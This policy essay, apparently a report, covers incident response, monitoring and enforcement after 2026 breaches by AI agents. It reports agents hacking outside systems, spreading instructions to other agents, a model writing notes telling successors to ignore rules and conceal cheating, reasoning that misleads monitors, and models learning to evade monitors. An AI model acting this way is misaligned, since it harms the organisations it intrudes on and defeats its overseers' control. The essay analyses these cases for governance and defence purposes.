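The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. This excludes actions caused by a prompt injection or by a hidden backdoor that someone deliberately trained into the model.

The company's response depends on this distinction. If an attacker misled the agent, the company needs to block the attacker and keep untrusted text away from the agent's tools. If the agent broke its limits by itself, the company may need to change the model, its training or its task. NIST's *AI Incident Management* similarly sets out one workstream for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction. NIST may split its main incident guide into two corresponding parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

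But investigators often can't tell the two apart at first. They see only that the customer list has left the company. To show that someone instructed the agent, they have to find the instructions, which may have been on a web page that has since changed or in a memory the agent saved weeks earlier. Not finding them doesn't prove there were none. The agent's own explanation isn't reliable evidence either.

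Groups of agents make this even harder. Before the Hugging Face break-in, many of OpenAI's agents acted after reading messages from other agents. If a rogue agent counts as an adversarial source, every agent that followed its messages was "instructed", and only the first one departed from its task. The agencies probably did not intend this reading, because their definition covers several agents acting in one incident, but their wording allows it.

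A company should treat an unexplained breach as a control incident until there is evidence of an attacker. Staff have to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the records whether or not an attacker was involved. Misclassifying the breach does more damage later, if the company blames an outsider and restarts an agent that acted by itself.

### Preparing for a breach and noticing it

The first two practices cover preparation. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's permissions and network access, and using computers that the company discards after a single task, so that nothing the agent leaves behind survives. Operators should look for ways an agent could keep running or return later, especially by copying its model weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. They should also agree on a scale of severity, practise with drills and give outsiders a way to report problems.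 Senior leaders should accept the risk before a run starts.

A reporting channel for outsiders is useful only if the victim knows whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face did not know this when it found the July intrusion.

To detect breaches, staff first write down what each agent may do, then monitor every layer from the model to the network. They can also plant canaries, such as a fake password that no legitimate task needs, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Canaries work well inside a company's own systems, but on the open web, where the Medicare agent was working, the company has to rely mostly on its record of the agent's requests.

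The monitors also need protection. The agencies advise operators to assume that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it. A monitor that is itself a language model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to check.

NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring after deployment, AI 800-4, drew on workshops with practitioners and a systematic review of research to identify current practices and challenges. On 14 May, NIST held a workshop on managing incidents, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, their main concern about detection was that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

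Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, and that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. These are practitioners' informed opinions, and they don't show how many companies monitor their agents or what share of breaches the monitors catch.

One of the workshop's technical priorities was to record more of an agent's reasoning. This would help investigators, but the reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. A company that uses reasoning records should therefore have at least one monitor that receives only the agent's actions.

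### Evidence that can't be recreated

The agencies recommend that once staff notice a breach, the company automatically shut down the affected run, pause similar agents and check whether those agents were involved. The company should preserve the model's weights, the test environment, the network logs and the agent's tool calls, including those that the system rejected. Rejected calls may show what the agent was trying to do, but they are easy to throw away because they had no effect.

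Investigators of ordinary software faults often repeat the steps that led to a fault until it happens again. Participants in the May workshop said this is difficult with AI because a system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. Suppose an agent breaks into a website in one of every 200 runs from the same starting point. Twenty reruns would have a 90% chance of showing nothing (0.995^20), and investigators would need about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing the break-in at least once. They may also be unable to recreate the starting point, because the website's owner will probably have repaired the site.

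A failed attempt to reproduce a breach is weak evidence that the agent did not cause it, so the original records matter more than for ordinary software. The agencies want tamper-proof logs with reliable timestamps, complete enough to reconstruct each step. They also recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with a model from a different family.

Keeping all this can conflict with privacy law. For instance, the reasoning of an agent that screens job applicants may be full of personal details that the company should delete. National Law Review advises companies to settle such conflicts before an incident, when they have time to decide what to keep and for how long.

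Poor records also make it harder to respond proportionately. Japan's AI safety institute warns that conventional incident response doesn't adequately handle decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. A company that can't tell how far a problem extends may have to suspend a whole system when only one part is at fault. The institute therefore proposes judging systems by how well people can observe and contain them.

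### Restarting the agent

Before restarting the agent, the company should rebuild it from verified copies, repair the weaknesses it exploited and check that the monitors and stop functions work. The agencies suggest replaying the record of the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. A replay avoids the problem with reruns because the recorded actions are the same each time. But it could lead a company to prepare only for an exact repeat, so testers should vary the details.

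Rebuilding needs to include any notes the agent can read. In September, OpenAI described models that had written their own instructions into summaries of their work. In one case during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. An agent restarted with such notes in its memory could repeat the behaviour even after the company had fixed everything else.

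If trainers penalise a model each time a monitor catches it visiting a forbidden site during training, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the site. The agencies are right to call for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. But developers may find it difficult to tell whether a model has learned to avoid the site or the monitor.

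### Seventy-two days and 84 days

Reporting is the last of the five stages, although the agencies want it to start earlier. They ask companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. Companies should also meet their legal duties to report, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency. Where appropriate, companies should inform the public as early as feasible.

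Two figures from a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga have become shorthand for how slowly this happened in 2026: 72 days for the Philadelphia tip and 84 days for the Medicare breach. Both are correct, but they measure different things.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer found out | 11 August (day 54) | 28 September (day 72) |
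| Developer told the organisation | 10 September (day 84) | 7 October (day 81) |

The Philadelphia dates come from the police department's statement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on the date of OpenAI's notice. The other two Australian dates are in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

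The two cases took almost equally long from start to notification when measured the same way. OpenAI found its breach sooner but waited 30 days to tell the Australians, while Anthropic waited nine days to tell the police. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Some of the delay was on Australia's side. Its own systems had not detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that also attracted hoaxes. The warning took another five days to reach the Australian Signals Directorate, and the public learned of the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged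 that it should have handled its response better.

### How many incidents there were

Nobody has a reliable total for unauthorised actions by AI agents. In the TechRadar opinion article, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of such actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He puts the real number at more than 80 and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He doesn't publish the list behind these figures, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

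Any total also depends on what counts as one incident. The UK AI Security Institute's ten runs with 19 unsanctioned actions could count as one incident, ten or 19.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki but did not disclose it, because it did not consider this a security incident. It acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

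On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports and a procedure for such decisions, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that affect a third party go on this slower track, which may explain why the six reports did not include the Medicare breach, even though OpenAI had known about it since August.

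The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have no deadline. A company has a good reason to delay publication if the details would help other attackers exploit an unrepaired weakness, but this does not justify delaying a private warning to the system's owner.

Public databases can't fill the gap. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects accounts of harm from AI, largely from news reports. Such databases are useful for finding similar cases, but they can't include incidents that only the developer knows about. They also can't provide a failure rate, because nobody records how many tasks agents complete without trouble. OpenAI similarly warned that its six reports don't show how often its models misbehave.

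### The organisations on the receiving end

The Mitiga executive mainly criticises the October practices for serving AI laboratories and neglecting their victims. Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the other organisations he lists were not training or testing the agents that reached them. He thinks the definitions add to the problem because the central concept excludes a company whose agent obeys a planted instruction, even though the damage may be the same.

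This criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies do tell laboratories to notify victims and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the breach. Victims can also use older guidance on intrusions, since a break-in by an agent is still an intrusion. But the agencies' guidance is voluntary, so victims depend on the laboratory being willing to help and doing so quickly.

A two-step notice would help. The laboratory could send a short warning within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its agent entered someone else's system, giving the time, the addresses the agent used and any credentials it took. The full analysis could follow weeks later. In the Medicare case, a warning on 14 August would have arrived 27 days sooner. Laboratories may object that early reports are often wrong. In slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting,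 and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned against deadlines that don't allow thorough analysis. That concern is fair for a final report but much less so for a first warning, which the laboratory can correct.

Faster notice doesn't help victims before the laboratory finds the breach, which took 54 days in one case and 72 in the other. For that period, victims need their own records. The Mitiga executive says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. If Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had followed that practice, its records of 18 June would have been due for deletion six days after OpenAI's e-mail arrived and one day after the Australian Signals Directorate heard about it. Keeping logs for a year would be a simple improvement. Organisations can also publish a security contact who checks messages even at weekends and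 can escalate urgent warnings immediately.

A business that uses another company's agent, like the furniture maker, can't preserve the weights of the model it rents and may never see the agent's full reasoning. But it can keep records written by its own e-mail, payment and database systems rather than by the agent. It can also use its contract to require the vendor to report incidents promptly and give it access to the vendor's records. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms of this kind. NIST has suggested that later phases of its work may cover agents more fully, according to ExecutiveGov.

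These businesses see near misses that laboratories don't, but they have little reason to publicise them. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI says the industry has no standard for reporting misbehaviour that falls short of a security incident. US aviation has addressed a similar reluctance since the 1970s by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. NIST plans to set up a group in which organisations exchange lessons from AI incidents. The group could offer similar confidentiality, but NIST is not a regulator, so it could not promise companies that reporting a near miss would protect them from penalties.

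## Enforcing red lines on companies and between states

An incident report is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it. To judge any means of enforcement, a regulator needs to know who would detect a breach, who would decide the response, how fast they could act and what would happen to the company. Statutory fines are the most familiar means, but they come after the harm and are small compared with the largest developers' revenue. In 2026, American officials and campaigners tried four other means, none based on a federal law written for AI.

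| Means | Who detects a problem | Who decides | Speed | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Government testers | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Finished in August; text unpublished |
| Export controls | A business partner of the developer | Commerce Department | Developer complied the same day | Lifted on 30 June |
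| State investigation | The developer's disclosures, then subpoenas | Attorney general, then a court | Nearly four months from disclosure to lawsuit | Lawsuit pending |
| Suit by campaign groups | Public reports of incidents | A court | Probably years | Pending; no order |

### Early access under a secret framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

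A framework like this could catch a model that is dangerously good at hacking. It is less suited to behavioural red lines, because a model that deceives its overseers but hacks poorly might never be covered. It also focuses on release, so it may miss breaches during internal tests.

Officials finished the framework around the start of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not published it. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the text and then sued for it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It withheld them despite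 a September agreement with Protect Democracy, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy makes some sense for the hacking tests, since a developer that knew the questions could train for them, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that large companies have read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, adds that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or whether a developer may still share them with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

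The Commerce Department's testing centre is poorly equipped to help. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research.

In late September, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a separate voluntary accord at the White House, promising "robust internal controls" (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates but no penalty for missing them. A regulator could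 still easily check whether each company had hired an auditor.

### The June export controls

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much harder line. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

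The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A "trusted partner" had found one in Fable, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence. It said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor weaknesses that other companies' models could also find. Neither side has described the technical changes that ended the dispute, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

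The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments, according to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Anthropic therefore remains under a form of supervision that no statute describes.

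OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials approved a wider launch on about 8 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The Foundation for American Innovation (*What Should Be Done*, 2026) and the Center for American Progress (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026) have different politics, but both argued that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing system. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, so the episode did little to settle the legal question.

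The order was fast, which matters if a model is already attacking someone. But it restricted who could use the models without limiting what the models could do. American employees could have kept running them inside the company, so an order like this would not have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

There is more agreement about the remedy than the dispute suggests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June system arbitrary, yet accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic agrees, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law could keep most of the speed if a court reviewed the order within days.

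### Investigations and lawsuits

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of a wider inquiry into the company's security incidents (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information.

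By 16 November, Bonta was no longer satisfied and had sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate monitoring or safeguards. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has ruled on these claims.

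The claim about withheld information may matter more in the long run, because a court can order a company to hand over details of incidents it chose not to disclose. The safety claim depends partly on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The company has called the incident the first of its kind, which helps its defence, but its staff had seen warning signs in May and June.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, is also investigating several AI laboratories, and 15 states led by Iowa have asked OpenAI about the break-in, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

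After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since ITWeb reports that the company paused some work on its Astra model after tests suggested the model could reach a critical level of hacking ability. If the test results prompted the pause, a capability threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework had more effect than the court case.

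On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups brought the most ambitious suit, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's property, including computers. The groups say they have been harmed themselves because the dangers forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

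The filing did not require the companies to change anything, as Tom's Guide explains in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The plaintiffs want the freeze to last until the technology is under control, according to their press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. A judge would have to decide what "under control" means without an agreed red line to apply. Florida's request for outside oversight is narrower and would be easier for a court to supervise.

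### Liability and prison

Liability makes a company pay for the damage its AI agents do. How well it deters depends on the size of the payment and the chance of having to make it. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a two-month safety pause and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone could prove it in court. The penalty would have to exceed $250 million for the pause to make financial sense. By comparison, California's AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

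New federal rules on liability are still proposals. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules together with mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous deployments, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Such bills are more likely to pass since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto them.

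Liability claims also require evidence, and victims often don't know whose agent was responsible, which is a good reason to pair liability with mandatory reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that companies' voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that the government needs powers to investigate serious incidents.

Some people want penalties for individuals because a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, told ITWeb that the only workable safeguards have "serious consequences, like jail time". The June executive order already instructs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law mostly requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against a manager whose AI agent attacked someone without being told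 to.

A new offence could instead cover acts within managers' control, such as concealing an incident or restarting a test after a serious alert without investigating it. It could also backfire if staff, to protect themselves and their managers, stopped writing down their concerns. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting employees who report problems promptly and reserving prison for deliberate concealment.

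### Assessors inside the laboratories

Assessors who work inside a company can find weaknesses earlier than investigators who arrive after an incident and depend on the evidence the company has kept. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. Outsiders are unlikely to learn this from a published safety framework.

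In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with assessors at the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

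| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Veto a report | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redact | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Delay | No stated right | OpenAI may request it |

These are better terms than most outside testers get, but redaction can still remove the information readers need most, as it did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. An assessor that hopes to keep its access may also find it hard to refuse a "request" for delay.

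Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners stationed in banks, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while the METR staff work inside a company by agreement with it. They can publish what they find, but the company decides whether to stop a test. Giving a regulator the unredacted reports would partly solve this. Illinois will take a step toward this in 2027, when its new law requires independent safety audits (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026)).

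### When the customer is the Pentagon

A developer can also set red lines by contract on how customers use its model. It decides what to forbid, and it can stop the service or sue if a customer breaches the contract. Detecting a breach is the difficult part, especially when the customer runs the model on classified systems that the developer can't freely inspect.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance tested this approach. Frenkel and Swanson report that in March, after Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on both, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and the company sued. The label could restrict federal agencies' use of Anthropic's models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic.

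The dispute over military use continued after the export controls ended in June. In August, the Center for American Progress said the administration was still fighting over the designation in federal courts. Transformer suspects that the June controls were partly retaliation. The Center finds the history troubling but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon could still turn to another supplier. A contract also does little to protect a seller from a customer that can use government powers against it. Congress could deal with both problems by writing the same two limits into law.

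### What one state could check in another

Countries that agree on a red line can't enforce it against each other in court as easily as California can sue OpenAI. Each country would want evidence that the others were complying, and the kind of evidence needed depends on what the red line forbids.

| Red line | What a state would have to show | What others can observe | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
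| Use: AI launching nuclear weapons | A person makes every launch decision | Very little without access to command systems | Military secrecy |
| Behaviour: an agent copying itself without approval | No unauthorised copies, including in tests | Incidents that victims notice or developers disclose | Undiscovered and concealed incidents |
| Capability: models above an agreed limit | No forbidden training run | Chips, large data centres and electricity use | Small hidden sites |

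Most research focuses on capabilities because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a treaty that would ban training above a set amount of computing. States would move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade.

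Tracking new chips is the most practical part of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three make the high-speed memory they need, and one makes the machines needed to print the chips. Inspectors could also monitor known data centres with cameras and power meters, or cut the power if they could not agree on what the chips were doing.

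Hidden data centres are the weak point in enforcement. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner.

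A site just below the satellite limit could still do a lot. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand chips would then complete 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in about 29 days:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

The limit would also need regular revision. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^25 operations today would need a tenth as many in about two years at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster one. Monitoring known sites would not reveal a training run elsewhere, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on declared chips can't rule out progress in secret data centres.

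Counting chips is even less useful for monitoring behaviour, because an agent can copy itself without a new training run, and the copy may need only a few chips. Inspectors would need incident reports, a right to examine logs, and protection for employees who revealed what a government or company had hidden. Australia did not detect OpenAI's intrusion into its Medicare portal, so states shouldn't assume they would notice most breaches from abroad.

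### The nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear treaties show that rivals can inspect one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, watches them remotely and takes environmental samples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers data centre inspections feasible now, although they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds further similarities between verifying nuclear and AI treaties, including the need to protect secrets and to count items with both civilian and military uses.

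The comparison with nuclear material holds for chips but not for models. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a country that hands over its stock no longer has it. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy. This is a strong reason to place the limit before training.

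Experts can also check a nuclear measurement against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent test that detects harmful behaviour in advance and convinces all experts. Two governments might agree that a model exists but disagree about whether it would deceive its operators.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel for AI rules in one way, because it bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A factory may use a substance to make plastics but not weapons. Inspectors visit declared factories, and a state can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. But inspectors can examine a factory's tanks, pipes and residues, whereas a data centre can switch from translating documents to training a forbidden model without any visible change to the building.

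Jackson and colleagues draw a different lesson from the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable instead of managing them. These bans support having red lines, but they don't make red lines easy to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no inspection system.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

Xi Jinping attended a state dinner at the White House in late September 2026, a week before the American companies signed their accord. The accord places no duties on Chinese developers. The 2024 agreement between the United States and China that people should control nuclear weapons also included no means of inspection.

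The chip trade makes further agreement harder. Lau and colleagues report that American officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for suspected smuggling, and restricted trade with it in November. Members of Congress want a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. A treaty would require China to declare all its AI chips, including any imported in breach of American export controls. The United States might have to promise not to punish the owners of declared chips, which would be politically difficult.

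Governments can negotiate AI red lines at the United Nations, but it has no inspectors to check whether they are followed. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel to review evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. The Dialogue next meets in May 2027. Finland and Norway have suggested a UN institution that would add a forum for urgent meetings, but someone would still have to detect that a model had crossed a threshold.

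### Surveillance, open weights and defectors

Inspections could expose trade secrets, military work and customers' data. Barnett's plan might also involve tracking and interviewing AI researchers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Supporters can reply that some checks reveal very little. One method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) limits how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, round trip, is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

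This check shows where a chip is but not what it is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the harder problem of recording the data that enter and leave a group of chips when neither side trusts the other's hardware. Such methods could reduce the need for inspectors to read everything, but they are newer than site visits. States could begin a treaty with location checks and site visits, and decide later whether to monitor researchers.

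Red lines are harder to enforce on open-weight models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few chips can run it. To enforce a ban after release, a government would have to search small offices and private homes. The best response is to test models before their weights become public, though this would delay or prevent some useful open models and leave more power with companies that keep their models closed.

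Many officials worry most about giving an advantage to countries that cheat. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he did not know the answer, because China might not pause. His concern is reasonable if only one country pauses. But an international agreement could take effect only after the main powers had declared their chips and admitted inspectors, and it could let each of them resume development if another broke the agreement.

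A state that hid 10,000 chips would also have only about 0.05% of the 20.2 million in the world, so other states could respond with vastly more computing power. This is reassuring only while dangerous models take a lot of computing power to build. If 10,000 chips were enough to train one, the other states' millions of chips would not undo the damage.

### Agreements between competitors

Companies could move faster than governments by agreeing on limits among themselves. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, saying laboratories should shut down if their experiments were unsafe, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

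US antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a joint promise to delay products could look like such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies on this ground, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

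Both positions are partly right. Companies can usually warn each other about a dangerous fault without discussing prices or release dates, so antitrust law is a poor reason to stay silent about incidents. A joint halt carries more antitrust risk, as does a private agreement on the perplexity limits that OpenAI has proposed. Congress could avoid the problem by setting those limits in law, so that the companies would not need to agree on them among themselves.
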